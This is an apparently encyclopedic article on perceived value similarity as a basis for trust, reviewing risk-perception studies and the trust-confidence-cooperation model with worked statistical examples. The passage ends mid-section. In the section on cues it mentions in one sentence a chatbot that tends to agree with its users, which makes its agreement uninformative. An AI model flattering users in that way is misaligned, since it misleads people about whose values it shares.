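# Perceived value similarity as a basis for trust in people and AI

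## Trust, confidence and shared values

Perceived value similarity is a person's judgment that an agent, human or not, shares the values that matter to that person in the situation at hand. Since the 1990s, psychologists who study how the public reacts to technical hazards have treated this judgment as a main source of trust. Researchers have since applied the idea to automated systems, from self-driving cars to chatbots, to learn whether people trust an agent more when it seems to share their values. An agent that seems to share a person's values may not actually do so.

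Choosing a guardian for one's child shows why shared values should matter for trust. A will can name the guardian, and a letter can list allergies, bedtimes and the school the parents prefer, but the parents cannot foresee every decision the guardian may face. The child may need an operation at eleven that two surgeons disagree about, or at fifteen she may want to leave school for a dance company or to stop going to church. The parents will not be there to object to the guardian's choice. Most candidates also have no record to consult, since hardly anyone has been a guardian before. So parents ask whether a candidate cares about the same things they do, in roughly the same order. If so, the guardian's choice in a case nobody imagined will probably be close to the one they would have made.

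For the child's inheritance, the same parents can instead put in writing that the money goes to education until she is twenty-five, have a lawyer check the accounts every year, and choose a trust company that can show how it has managed other families' money for decades. With these supports, it hardly matters whether the accountant thinks music lessons are worth more than football. Value similarity matters most without them, when the agent has to make moral judgments that nobody can turn into rules and test in advance. The economist Partha Dasgupta, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that trust is relevant "before one can monitor the actions of" others. A parent choosing a guardian will never be able to monitor that guardian. Milder versions of the parent's position are common because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*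 points out, people constantly plan around more information than they could gather and verify alone.

### Trust, confidence and reliance

Social scientists often define trust as a psychological state in which one intends to accept vulnerability because one has positive expectations of another's intentions or behavior. This definition comes from Denise Rousseau and colleagues and is quoted in *Trust in motives, trust in competence* (Twyman, Harvey and Harries, 2008). Because it includes expectations about behavior alone, it covers someone who expects a lift to work because it has never fallen, without crediting it with intentions. For the study of shared values, it helps to separate trust from confidence. Trust, in the narrower sense, is willingness to make oneself vulnerable to an agent because of a judgment about its intentions or values. Confidence is the expectation, based on past performance,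 that an agent or system will perform as it has before. A later theory, the trust-confidence-cooperation model, treats trust and confidence as separate routes to cooperation.

Reliance is acting on an agent's advice or decision. A passenger who despises an airline still relies on it when she boards, and a patient who says he trusts his doctor may not take the pills he was prescribed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually, though not unanimously, hold that people who rely on one another in a way that rules out betrayal do not trust one another. Researchers also disagree about what kind of thing trust is. Robbins (2016), a sociologist, defines it as a belief about someone's trustworthiness, whereas Rousseau and colleagues define it as an intention. This disagreement matters little to the theory of shared values, as long as nobody mistakes a belief, a willingness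 or a questionnaire rating for the act of relying.

Robbins also ties trust to "a particular matter at hand", which comes close to the idea of salient values. A person's values are the things they think worth pursuing or protecting, in some order of priority. Salient values are the ones they think matter in the present situation, which may not be the ones they rank highest in general. A devout mother may put faith above everything else but, when she needs a babysitter for one evening, care only that the sitter is patient and stays off the phone. Faith would matter again if she were choosing a guardian for her child, so she could sensibly trust a neighbor to babysit but not to raise the child.

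### Earle and Cvetkovich's claim

The psychologists Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich, both at Western Washington University, gave the idea its first full statement in *Social Trust* (1995). *Trust in the Lives of Young People*, citing them, describes social trust as trust in people who may be unfamiliar but who share one's cultural values. Earle and Cvetkovich argued against what they saw as an almost universal assumption, that people trust an institution after reasoning that it is competent and responsible.

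Earle and Cvetkovich had two main objections to the assumption that trust depends on evidence of competence and responsibility, and they later summarized both in a chapter on risk management. First, they argued that people trust largely to reduce the complexity they have to deal with, but a citizen who must first collect evidence that a nuclear regulator is competent and responsible has taken on more complexity. Second, they argued that competence and responsibility are the standards of one culture, which the traditional account treats as universal. Shared values meet both objections, because a person can judge them with little study and different groups can base trust on different values.

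Cvetkovich and Winter (2004), in *Seeing Eye-to-Eye on Natural Resource Management*, credit the 1995 book with the salient value similarity model, which researchers went on to test. In their studies of the US Forest Service, which manages the national forests, citizens trusted the agency when they perceived its salient values as similar to their own and distrusted it when they perceived them as different. Cvetkovich and Winter then complicated this account by considering whether people saw the agency acting on the values they attributed to it and, where it did not, whether they thought it had a legitimate reason.

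*Social Trust* distinguishes pluralistic trust, which arises within groups and rests on values the members already hold, from cosmopolitan trust, which reaches across groups and rests on values that are still emerging. The book traces a gradual movement toward the cosmopolitan form, so its argument is less tribal than "trust people like yourself". Trust may therefore depend partly on what the two sides could come to value together, which can't be settled by comparing their current values.

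The first complaint, about complexity, explains why people might prefer to judge values rather than evidence, since judging values takes less effort. It gives no reason to think that the easier judgment is more accurate. Some of the same facts also have a rival explanation. Twyman and colleagues note that people may compare an agent's values with an ideal, such as honesty or lack of bias, as well as with their own. Parents might well prefer a scrupulous aunt who does not share their religion, but who has promised to bring their child up in it and keeps her promises, to a fellow believer who is careless with the truth. One can fit this case to the theory by calling promise-keeping the salient value, but that flexibility makes the theory hard to refute.

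*Trust and Risk Perception* (Siegrist, 2021), a critical review by one of the main researchers in this tradition, concludes that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and with the group of people asked. It also concludes that most of the studies are surveys, which give limited information about causes. People who already trust an agency may come to assume that it shares their values, so a survey that finds trust and perceived similarity together is as consistent with that explanation as with Earle and Cvetkovich's.

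### Seeming similar and being similar

Perceived value similarity is the degree to which a person believes an agent shares their values. Actual value similarity is the degree to which the agent's choices, across situations, follow that person's priorities. Because the second definition refers only to choices, it applies equally to an aunt, a government agency and a piece of software, and it leaves open what, if anything, the agent feels about those priorities. The two kinds of similarity can differ even when everyone has been careful. Philosophers draw a parallel distinction between justified and well-grounded trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust, trust is justified when it is rational, for instance because it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when its object is trustworthy. Parents can interview a candidate for years and have good reason to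 choose him, but still be wrong about him.

Even actual similarity does not make an agent trustworthy in every respect. Eiser and White, in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding*, observe that people who are uncertain look for an adviser who knows more than they do and is motivated to tell them what he or she believes to be true. Shared values bear on the motive, but a guardian with exactly the parents' priorities may still not know how to care for a toddler with a fever.

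People also mistake similar backgrounds, personalities and opinions for shared values. A cousin from the same town, church and school may have drawn the opposite lessons from them, and two easygoing people may have quite different goals. Shared opinions mislead most often because they look so much like shared values. Two neighbors may both oppose an incinerator, one to protect her children's lungs and the other to protect the price of his house, but they will stop agreeing when the company offers to compensate homeowners. Two people with the same priorities may also disagree about the incinerator because one of them has misread the emissions data.

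Twyman and colleagues tried to separate two of these in an experiment with 152 students at University College London. The students estimated the yearly risk of death from activities such as hang-gliding, mining and taking ecstasy, advised by one person from a government agency and one from a consumer organization. Beforehand, each student had agreed or disagreed with five statements, including that money matters more than most things and that being sociable is good. The experimenters then showed a photograph of each adviser next to a short text. One adviser had supposedly given the same five answers as the student, and the other the opposite five. Separately, one adviser matched the student in sex and age group, and the other in neither.

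The team measured trust in two ways. Students rated how far they trusted each source, and the experimenters calculated reliance from how close each student's estimate came to each adviser's figure. For example, if the more accurate adviser estimates 10 deaths per million, the less accurate one estimates 20 and the student settles on 12, the student's figure is 8 from the less accurate adviser's and 2 from the more accurate one's. Reliance on the more accurate adviser is then 8 / (8 + 2), or 0.8, where 0.5 would mean equal weight.

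Shared values raised trust on these measures, and so did similarity in age and sex, with no sign that either effect depended on the other. Twyman and colleagues cautioned that the experiment could not show that people use age and sex as a stand-in for values, because every student had also read about the advisers' values. Testing that would require a version in which students learn nothing about the advisers' values.

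The first result is odd. The students leaned toward the like-minded adviser even though this could not, on average, improve their estimates, because the experimenters had set the advisers' accuracy independently of their values. It is also doubtful that views on sociability were salient values in the strict sense, since they have little to do with the dangers of canoeing.

Some of the ambiguity comes from the scale used to measure value similarity. To check that the texts had worked, the experimenters used a six-item scale by Earle and Cvetkovich, on which people place an agent between pairs of phrases such as "share my values" and "different values". The advisers meant to seem similar averaged 5.54 out of 7, and the others 3.29. The other five items cover the agent's goals, direction, views, actions and way of thinking, so a person who merely agrees with an agency's opinions could score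 it high on several of them. The scale also measures only perception, and adding items would not make it a measure of how the agent will choose.

### What a cue can teach

People can't observe each other's values directly, so they infer them from observable cues, such as a statement, a choice or a group label. They do this quickly. In a chapter on how people arrive at judgments of trust, Cvetkovich asks the reader to imagine a newspaper report that officials at an unfamiliar hazardous plant have hidden its poor safety records. He then asks whether the plant's managers can be trusted to negotiate an evacuation plan in the community's interest. He suggests that most people answer at once, on almost no information.

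A quick answer may still be a good one. That depends on how much more often one kind of agent produces the cue than the other. Managers who put their neighbors' safety first would seldom hide safety records, and managers who put costs first might do so fairly often, so the report is informative even though it is short. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number: the probability of the cue if the agent shares one's values, divided by its probability if the agent does not. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives

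odds after the cue = odds before the cue × likelihood ratio

where the odds are the probability that the agent shares one's values divided by the probability that it does not.

In an example with invented numbers, a candidate guardian who shares a mother's values would agree with her on 90% of hard questions about children, and one who does not would agree on 30%. The likelihood ratio of a single agreement is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so it triples the odds that the candidate shares her values. If she starts out 50% confident of this, or at odds of 1 to 1, one agreement raises her confidence to 75%, or 3 to 1. A second would raise it to 90%, or 9 to 1, provided the second question does not simply repeat the first. If she had been suspicious and started at 10%, one agreement would have raised her confidence to only 25%.

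Here, a disagreement is more informative than an agreement. A similar candidate disagrees 10% of the time and a dissimilar one 70%, so the likelihood ratio is 1/7, and one disagreement lowers the mother's probability that the candidate is similar from 50% to 12.5%. Parents who end the interview after the first few pleasant agreements may miss its most useful part.

The calculation treats agents as either sharing one's values or not, although similarity comes in degrees. It also requires an estimate of how often dissimilar agents give the cue, which is the figure people are least likely to have. It is still useful for choosing questions. Almost every candidate will say that he wants the child to be happy. If 99% of the similar candidates say it and 97% of the others do, the likelihood ratio is about 1.02, and the answer raises the mother's confidence that a candidate shares her values from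 50% to roughly 50.5%. Asking whether a bored fourteen-year-old should have to keep up the piano would separate the candidates better.

If the dissimilar agent gives the cue exactly as often as the similar one, the ratio is 1 and the odds are the same after the cue as before it. The mother then learns nothing from the cue, however warmly she receives it, and even twenty such agreements leave the odds unchanged. A candidate who has found out what she likes to hear can cause this on purpose, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its users can cause it without anyone intending it.

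## Pesticides, nuclear power and sweeteners: the first test of value similarity

Few people who drink diet cola have checked whether its sweetener is safe. They rely on strangers: the manufacturer, the scientists who ran the trials and the regulator who reviewed the results. The public relies on strangers in the same way for nuclear power and pesticides, where more is at stake. *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception* (Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth, 2000) tested whether Earle and Cvetkovich's theory could explain what students at the University of Zurich thought of these three technologies.

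The survey tested a causal chain with two links. In the first, taken from Earle and Cvetkovich, people trust the institutions and persons connected with a technology whose salient values seem similar to their own. In the second, that trust raises the benefits people see in the technology and lowers the risks they see in it. For example, a student who thinks the people who run nuclear plants care about what she cares about would trust them, and would therefore consider the plants safer and more useful than a distrustful classmate does, even if she doesn't know how a reactor works.

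Researchers in this tradition usually measure value similarity much as Twyman and colleagues did when they checked their advisers. People rate, from 1 to 7, statements that an organization shares their values, opinions and goals, thinks as they do and acts as they would. Later researchers have adapted these statements to machines. The statements name no particular value, so a student who wants cheap electricity and another who wants to leave no waste to her grandchildren can both give the same operator a low score. This suits a theory about salient values, because the researcher doesn't have to guess which values a person has in mind.

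Siegrist and colleagues reported that the model explained perceptions of all three technologies very well. The range of cases counts in the model's favor. Shoppers can avoid sweeteners, while people who live near a reactor can't opt out of it, so the pattern probably does not depend on something peculiar to nuclear power. The sample was narrow, though, since it consisted of students at one Swiss university. Across surveys, estimates of the share of variation in perceived risk that is associated with trust range from about 5% to about 70%, and the Zurich figures are among the high ones. A low estimate makes sense where people trust the managers but doubt that anyone can control the hazard.

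### Why the link between risk and benefit shrank

People who think a technology is dangerous also tend to think it is useless. This is a little strange, since risk and usefulness are separate, and they often rise together among the things people keep using. People would not accept the side effects of chemotherapy, for example, for a trivial gain. Trust may help explain the link between perceived risk and perceived benefit, which diminished when Siegrist and colleagues controlled for trust in the Zurich survey.

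To control for trust is, roughly, to compare only people who trust the industry equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trust in the nuclear industry correlates −0.7 with perceived risk and 0.6 with perceived benefit, and that risk and benefit correlate −0.5 with each other. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation.) If trust were the only thing tying risk to benefit, they would correlate −0.7 × 0.6 = −0.42, which is most of the −0.5. The correlation that remains among people with equal trust is the partial correlation:

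(−0.5 − (−0.42)) / √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.6²)) = −0.08 / 0.57 ≈ −0.14

In the model, judgments of risk and benefit are related because both depend on whom a person trusts. Someone who trusts the makers and regulators of sweeteners believes their claims that the product is harmless and helps with weight loss, while someone who distrusts them discounts both claims. If the model is right, an agency that advertises a pesticide's benefits to a distrustful public will not calm people's fears by doing so, and may not even convince them of the benefits.

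But the correlation between perceived risk and benefit would shrink in much the same way even if trust had no effect on either. Suppose that each student likes or dislikes nuclear power, and that this attitude produces all her other answers. Let the attitude correlate 0.9 with trust, −0.8 with perceived risk and 0.75 with perceived benefit. Risk and benefit then correlate −0.60. Among students with equal trust, the correlation drops to about −0.22, because trust is a good indicator of the attitude and holding it constant removes much of the attitude's effect. So the shrinkage that Siegrist and colleagues observed is what their model predicts, but it would also be expected if trust were only a symptom of the attitude.

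Psychologists call one version of this second possibility the affect heuristic, which is the tendency to judge both the risks and the benefits of a thing by how good or bad one feels about it. More than twenty years after the Zurich survey, Siegrist was still discussing how trust and the affect heuristic are related.

### Which comes first

The problem is not limited to one rival explanation. A survey of this kind provides correlations among answers, and a causal model "fits" when the correlations it implies match those in the data. In the simplest part of the Zurich model, value similarity causes trust, and trust lowers perceived risk. If value similarity and trust correlate at 0.8, and trust and perceived risk at −0.7, the model implies a correlation of −0.56 between value similarity and perceived risk.

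Reversing both arrows gives a second model that also implies correlations of 0.8, −0.7 and −0.56. In this model, a student's fear of nuclear power makes her distrust the industry, and her distrust convinces her that its values are very different from her own. A third model, in which trust comes first and shapes both of the other judgments, implies the same correlations. No sample is large enough to distinguish the three models, because they predict the same survey results. Distinguishing them requires other evidence, such as answers from the same people at different times or an experiment that changes one variable and measures the others.

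Poortinga and Pidgeon (2006), in *Prior attitudes, salient value similarity, and dimensionality*, considered the reversed order. They distinguished three approaches to trust. The dimensional approach breaks trust down into components such as competence, care and openness. The salient value similarity approach derives it from shared values. The associationist approach treats it as a result of the attitude a person already holds. They combined the three in one causal model and tested whether it was plausible on three British datasets about genetically modified food.

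In their model, perceived value similarity is itself an effect, which they could predict from the combination of a person's prior attitude and the attitude that the person attributed to the other party. An opponent of genetically modified food will probably feel that her values are similar to those of a campaign group that wants it withdrawn from sale and different from those of a company that sells the seed, while a supporter will feel the reverse. Knowing that the company favors the technology is therefore not enough to predict whether a person will feel that it shares her values, unless her own attitude to the technology is also known.

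Poortinga and Pidgeon's findings still support part of Earle and Cvetkovich's account, because value similarity came before other important trust judgments. But in the Zurich model, people form an opinion of the technology through their trust in its managers. In Poortinga and Pidgeon's account, people already have an opinion of the technology, and they judge whether its managers share their values partly by whether the managers agree with that opinion.

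On the Zurich account, a food regulator that shows it shares the public's concern for children's health will gain trust, and that trust will reduce fears about genetically modified crops. But on the prior-attitude account, an opponent of the crops who learns that the regulator approved them will take the approval as evidence that it doesn't really share her concern.

Poortinga and Pidgeon went further, questioning whether detailed modelling is useful at all. Their results suggested that the various judgments relevant to risk express a more general attitude toward genetically modified food. If they are right, value similarity, trust and perceived risk vary together because they all reflect that attitude, not because one leads to the next.

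Their argument does not settle the matter either, because a combined model that is plausible on three datasets could still have its causal arrows pointing the wrong way. The topic probably also helped the associationist side, since genetically modified food was being loudly debated in Britain and many people had already made up their minds. The associationist account is harder to apply when a hazard is new. A reader who first hears of a plant from the newspaper, as in Cvetkovich's example, has no prior attitude to the plant, though she may have one to companies in general.

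Two experiments on the same subject make more progress on the question of direction. *The role of similarity cues in the development of trust in sources* (2009) describes how readers judged a journalist who wrote about genetically modified food. In the first experiment, with 261 participants, readers trusted him more when his attitude matched their own, and perceived similarity mediated this effect. Taken alone, that result could come from confirmatory bias, the tendency to believe whatever supports one's existing view. A reader who dislikes modified food finds an article against it convincing, and so trusts its writer.

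The second experiment, with 172 participants, addressed that possibility. The journalist expressed an attitude on an unrelated subject, and whether readers agreed with it also influenced how much they trusted him on modified food. Confirmatory bias can't easily explain this, because his view on the other subject didn't confirm anything readers believed about food. Perceived similarity apparently affects trust by itself.

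These results support the first link in the Zurich chain, from similarity to trust. They give less support to the second, from trust to perceived risk, since a reader may trust a journalist more without changing her mind about the risks of the crops. The evidence that perceived similarity is the mediating step is also weaker than the rest, because the first experiment varied the journalist's attitude and participants then reported their own impressions of similarity. The second result fits poorly with the word "salient". If a reader trusts someone on modified food because they agree about something else, the shared values are not really the ones that matter in that situation. Similarly, the London students favored an adviser who shared their views on money and sociability.

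### Whether the similarity items and the trust items differ

Siegrist and colleagues hypothesized that value similarity causes trust, so they needed a notion of trust that does not already include shared values. Surveys in this field generally treat social trust as a willingness to rely on those responsible for managing a technology or some other matter of public safety, which leaves open why people rely on them. If trust were defined as a willingness based on a judgment of values, the hypothesis would be true by definition and could not be tested.

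However, defining a concept separately does not guarantee that people will answer questions about it differently. Earlier work by Poortinga on how people see government regulation of risks gives some reason to doubt that they will. It covered five risk cases and asked about several supposed dimensions of trust. A principal-component analysis, which looks for the few combinations of items that account for most of the differences between people's answers, found the same two in each of the five samples. One was a general trust dimension that combined competence, care, fairness and openness. The other was skepticism about how risk policies come about.

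Competence and care are different qualities, since an inspector can be kind but incompetent. If people still rate an agency about the same on both, they are probably reporting an overall impression of it. They are then unlikely to distinguish sharply between "this agency acts as I would" and "I trust this agency".

Measurement error makes the overlap harder to see. Every questionnaire contains some noise, which pulls the correlation between two scales toward zero. Psychologists estimate the size of this effect from each scale's reliability, a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how consistently it measures. Suppose value similarity and trust correlate at 0.75, and their scales have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. Dividing 0.75 by √(0.9 × 0.8) gives a correlation of about 0.88 between what the two scales measure. The scales would then be close to interchangeable, and a strong path from one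 to the other would be little more than the same judgment correlated with itself.

Perceived value similarity and trust don't always occur together. A conservative engineer may say that she trusts a nuclear inspector whose politics she can't stand, because his record of closing unsafe plants gives her confidence in him. A mother may be sure that a neighborhood group shares her values and still not let it decide which pesticides are safe. A survey would need enough people like these two to show that its scales for value similarity and trust measure different things. An experiment can avoid this problem by measuring reliance as well as ratings, as Twyman and colleagues did.

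### Similarity calculated from people's values

Another way to avoid the overlap is to calculate similarity from the values people report instead of asking them whether anyone shares their values. Beilmann and Lilleoja (2015), in *Social Trust and Value Similarity*, did this with answers from 51,308 people in 29 countries in the 2012 European Social Survey. They noted that the Zurich test had used only students, whereas the European survey interviewed nationally representative samples face to face.

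The survey asked how important each person found 21 things, including being rich, living in secure surroundings, equal treatment for everyone, being loyal to friends and having a good time. Beilmann and Lilleoja ranked each person's 21 answers and then ranked the 21 average scores for that person's country. They measured the person's value similarity as the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

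A shortened example with five of the values shows how the score is calculated. Suppose a country ranks them loyalty, security, equality, fun, wealth, and a man puts security above loyalty and wealth above fun but otherwise agrees. Four of his values are one rank away from the country's, so the squared differences in rank add up to 4. The formula for Spearman's correlation, 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)), gives 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. In the real data, the average person scored 0.46, and country averages ranged from 0.33 in Israel to 0.56 in Spain.

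They measured trust by averaging answers to three questions: whether most people can be trusted, whether most people would be fair or take advantage, and whether people mostly try to be helpful. They then correlated that average with value similarity and compared three groups of countries, sorted by how trusting their people were on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Average trust in the country | Countries | Correlation between value similarity and trust |
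|---|---|---|
| Above 6 | Denmark, Sweden, Norway, Iceland, Finland | 0.144 |
| Between 5 and 6 | Eleven countries, mostly in Western Europe | 0.072 |
| Below 5 | Thirteen countries, mostly in Eastern and Southern Europe | −0.045 |
| All levels | All 29 | 0.055 |

Overall, the correlation between value similarity and trust was only 0.055, which means that value similarity accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in trust. With more than 50,000 people, any correlation above roughly 0.01 passes the usual test of statistical significance, so passing it doesn't show that the link is important. Even in Denmark, where the link was strongest, the correlation was only about 0.2. In Slovakia and Albania it was negative, so people with more typical values trusted others slightly less.

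Beilmann and Lilleoja conclude that the relationship between value similarity and trust is stronger between countries than between individuals, and they report a correlation of 0.754 between countries' average value similarity and average trust. The averages they print do not support this, because the correlation calculated from them is about 0.2. The larger number may come from a different comparison in the paper, between how trusting a country is and how strongly value similarity is related to trust within it, a pattern that is clear from the table.

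None of this refutes the salient value similarity model, because the European data concern a different kind of trust and similarity. The trust is in people generally, not in a particular agency or for a particular task. The values are a person's general priorities, and respondents were not asked which of them mattered in a given situation. Similarity is calculated against a national average that respondents cannot see, so someone could be very close to it and still feel that few people share their values. The calculated score is closer to actual value similarity than the Zurich items are, because it does not depend on what people believe about each other. But it also relies on what people say they value, and it leaves out how they choose. The European data do count against the looser claim that people who share the common values of their society will therefore trust the strangers in it.

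To explain the change of sign between the high-trust and low-trust countries, Beilmann and Lilleoja propose that some values may make people more trusting, whether or not others share them. Suppose that caring for others' well-being is one of these values. In a country where most people rank it near the top, a person with typical values does too, and is therefore more trusting. In a country where most people rank it low, a person with typical values also ranks it low, and is less trusting than the few who rank it high. Value similarity is then associated with trust in the first country and distrust in the second, although the value has the same effect in both.

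They add that such a pattern could sustain itself. In a trusting society, children learn early that trusting others is beneficial, and the experience strengthens the values that favor trust. Where few people trust, those who try to cooperate get exploited and learn the opposite. Beilmann and Lilleoja leave this as a hypothesis for further research. Testing it would mean comparing people who rank caring for others equally high, to see whether those whose other values are more typical of their country still trust more.

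## Mobile-phone radiation and the trust-confidence-cooperation model

A company that wants to put up a phone mast near a school can try to reassure parents by convincing them that it cares about their children's health as much as they do, or by showing them fifteen years of measurements in which its masts stayed within the legal limits. The Zurich survey of pesticides, nuclear power and sweeteners covered shared values but not past performance, while the trust-confidence-cooperation (TCC) model covers both. In *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model in the Applied Context*, Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher (2003) tested the model on Swiss people's views of the electromagnetic fields that phone masts and power lines give off.

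The model starts with two kinds of information a person has about an agent, morality information and performance information. *On the Relation Between Trust and Fairness in Environmental Risk Management* (Earle and Siegrist, 2008) defines morality information as actions that reflect the agent's values, and performance information as the behavior of an object, meaning something the person does not treat as an agent.

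The person uses morality information to judge whether the agent's values resemble those currently active in her own mind. If they do, she expects the agent to act as she would, and she trusts it. She uses performance information to judge how well the agent has done, which raises or lowers her confidence in it. Regulations and procedures that limit the agent's actions also increase her confidence. Trust and confidence each make her more willing to cooperate, for example by accepting a phone mast in her neighborhood, supporting a policy or buying a product.

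A mother who trusts the phone company may therefore accept a mast without asking for measurements. The conservative engineer who can't stand a nuclear inspector's politics may still cooperate because of the inspector's record. In the model, both cooperate, but for different reasons, and different news would change their minds.

People can take the same event as information about a company's values or about its performance. If a phone company switches off a mast for a month after a faulty reading, one parent may conclude that it puts safety before revenue, and another that its equipment breaks down. The interpretation depends largely on whether people think of the company as an agent with values or as a machine that works or doesn't. On this account, people who find an AI system capable but not caring could have confidence in it without trusting it.

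### The Swiss telephone survey

In 2002, Siegrist and colleagues conducted a telephone survey of a random sample of 1,313 Swiss residents aged 18 to 74, a much broader group than the Zurich students. They analyzed the answers with structural equation modeling, which uses the correlations among answers to estimate all the links in a causal diagram together. They reported that the TCC model explained the data very well after minor modifications, and that both trust and confidence affected people's willingness to cooperate. The modifications weaken the test a little, because a model adjusted to fit one set of data will usually fit that set better than it fits a new sample.

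A model can fit well even when some of its links are weak. Twyman and colleagues point out that the Swiss results departed from the theory in two ways. Past performance was only weakly linked to confidence, and trust affected confidence directly.

Some invented path values show why this matters. A path value of 0.5 means that when one variable is a standard deviation higher, the next is half a standard deviation higher, other things being equal. Suppose the values are:

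- value similarity to trust, 0.8
- trust to cooperation, 0.4
- trust to confidence, 0.5
- past performance to confidence, 0.2
- confidence to cooperation, 0.4

Multiplying the coefficients along a route gives its effect. Past performance has an effect of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 on cooperation. Value similarity has an effect of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 through trust alone, and another 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16 because trust raises confidence, for a total of 0.48. With these numbers, value similarity matters six times as much as past performance, and much of the confidence people report comes from value similarity.

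Siegrist and colleagues suggested that their respondents were too unfamiliar with electromagnetic fields to judge anyone's past performance, and so relied on trust instead. This is plausible, since few people could say how well a phone company has kept to radiation limits. Earle and Siegrist tested the explanation in a 2006 questionnaire study that compared a risk respondents knew well with one they did not. As expected, past performance had a stronger link to confidence for the familiar risk. But the results for the unfamiliar risk did not match the Swiss pattern exactly, because this time the weak link was between confidence and cooperation. Unfamiliarity therefore seems to weaken the route through confidence, but not always at the same point.

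### How values affect the reading of a record

Siegrist and Earle connected the model's two routes. They hold that people judge an agent's performance in light of their trust or distrust of it, so information about its morality governs how they interpret information about its performance. They drew on earlier psychological research on how people form impressions of one another, which found that information about morality tends to dominate information about performance.

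The trust-confidence-cooperation model applies, for example, to a mother deciding whether to accept an official inspector's assurance that the phone mast by the school is safe. She cares more about children's health than about good phone reception. She knows whether the inspector shares that priority and whether his past readings have been accurate.

| | Good record | Bad record |
|---|---|---|
| **He shares her values** | She trusts him and has confidence in him, and readily accepts the mast. | She puts his errors down to bad luck or poor equipment. Her confidence falls only a little, and she may still accept the mast. |
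| **He does not share her values** | She suspects that he got easy cases or hid his failures. Her confidence stays low, and she probably objects. | She takes his errors as proof of what she already thought, and objects. |

It is hard to tell from data whether people do this. Suppose the mother rates her confidence from 0 to 10. If values had no effect on how she read the record, she might give any inspector 7 for a good record and 3 for a bad one. If she excuses the errors of the inspector who shares her values, she might give him 5 instead of 3 for a bad record. If she also discounts the successes of the one who doesn't, she might give him 5 instead of 7 for a good record. A good record then raises her confidence by two points for either inspector, and shared values raise it by two points whatever the record. A test for an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the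 level of the other, would find none, even though her view of the inspectors' values has halved the effect of their records. Her leniency and suspicion would instead appear as a direct effect of trust on confidence, like the one in the Swiss survey.

Discounting a record because of the agent's values can be reasonable if the agent keeps the record itself. Suppose a candid company reports no breaches of the radiation limit 90% of the time when its masts are safe and 30% of the time when they are not. Its clean report has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of safety. A company that hides its breaches might report none 95% of the time whether or not its masts are safe, so its clean report has a ratio of 1 and the parents learn nothing from it. But if an independent laboratory takes the measurements, they are equally informative about both companies. Parents who still excuse the company they like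 and suspect the one they don't are making a mistake, and could keep trusting an incompetent company despite the evidence against it.

Outside checks may also change how much people care about values. Zheng et al. (2023), in *When does competence matter*, study how a person's character affects the weight others give to his competence. One of their findings suggests that assurance from the situation can substitute for good character, so people can see someone's competence as useful to them without relying entirely on signs of his character. In the table, this would matter most for the inspector with a good record and the wrong values. If a laboratory rechecked his readings, the mother might accept the mast after all.

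### Fair procedures and unwelcome decisions

Earle and Siegrist used two mail surveys in the fall of 2004 to test a related prediction of the TCC model, that fair procedures count for little when people have strong moral views about the issue. This follows because procedures play the same role in the model as performance. They compare such cases to an argument among experts on gun ownership, in which neither side's evidence convinced the other. By contrast, many researchers believe that officials earn trust by following fair procedures, whatever they decide.

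In the American survey, 525 residents of Washington State each read about a decision by public officials. It concerned either the depletion of natural resources such as fish stocks and forests, which people in a pretest had rated as personally important, or medical X-rays and radiation therapy, which they had not. The officials had either invited the public to take part or left the matter to experts. They then tightened the controls on the hazard or kept them to a minimum. Respondents rated their trust in the officials from 1 to 5, with these averages:

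| Issue | Decision | Public took part | Public did not take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish stocks and forests | Tighter controls | 3.22 | 3.14 |
| Fish stocks and forests | Minimal controls | 2.64 | 2.58 |
| Medical radiation | Tighter controls | 3.82 | 3.70 |
| Medical radiation | Minimal controls | 4.03 | 3.75 |

On fish stocks and forests, the decision changed trust by almost 0.6 points, while public participation had no statistically significant effect (less than 0.1 points). On medical radiation, the decision had no significant effect on trust, and participation had a small one. Respondents' opinions of fish policy also affected how fair they thought the procedure was. They rated the fairness of a closed procedure that led to tighter controls at 3.17, and that of an open one that led to minimal controls at 3.01.

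Fish stocks and X-rays differ in many ways besides moral importance, so the Swiss survey used a single issue, genetically engineered food. Earle and Siegrist divided the 759 respondents in half by how important the issue was to them. Among those who cared more, trust averaged about 3.3 when officials tightened controls and about 2.7 when they did not. Among those who cared less, trust was slightly higher when officials kept controls to a minimum. Respondents rated the open procedure as fairer, but it did not make them trust the officials more.

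The results fit the model, but they are not strong evidence that values govern how people interpret a record of past performance, because a public hearing is different from a history of accurate measurements. The questionnaires included items on value similarity, past performance and confidence, but Earle and Siegrist left them out of this analysis because they were not directly relevant to the question about fairness. The open and closed procedures also did not differ much in perceived fairness. In the American pretest, students rated the open one 3.39 out of 5 and the closed one 2.83. A starker contrast, such as officials taking bribes, might have had more effect, even on fish policy.

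Earle and Siegrist assume that respondents inferred the officials' values from the decision, but people who want tighter controls may simply think well of anyone who imposes them. Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl (2003), in *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods*, concluded that people's attitudes to these foods shaped how much they trusted information sources and what they thought of the sources' motives. Poortinga and Pidgeon reached a similar view from British data. Both explanations would predict that people who worry about overfishing trust officials who protect fish.

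In Earle and Siegrist's model, trust usually makes a procedure seem fair, but a fair procedure can create trust if people have nothing else to judge the officials' values by, or if fairness is the value that matters most to them. Both claims are sensible, but together they allow the researchers to explain an effect in either direction. The prediction about moral importance is more useful because the results could have contradicted it.

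### An experiment with accurate and inaccurate advisers

Earlier evidence for the TCC model came from questionnaires, but in the London experiment Twyman and colleagues gave students a record to learn from and measured whether they relied on it. Each student estimated risks with the help of two advisers, one like-minded and one with opposite views.

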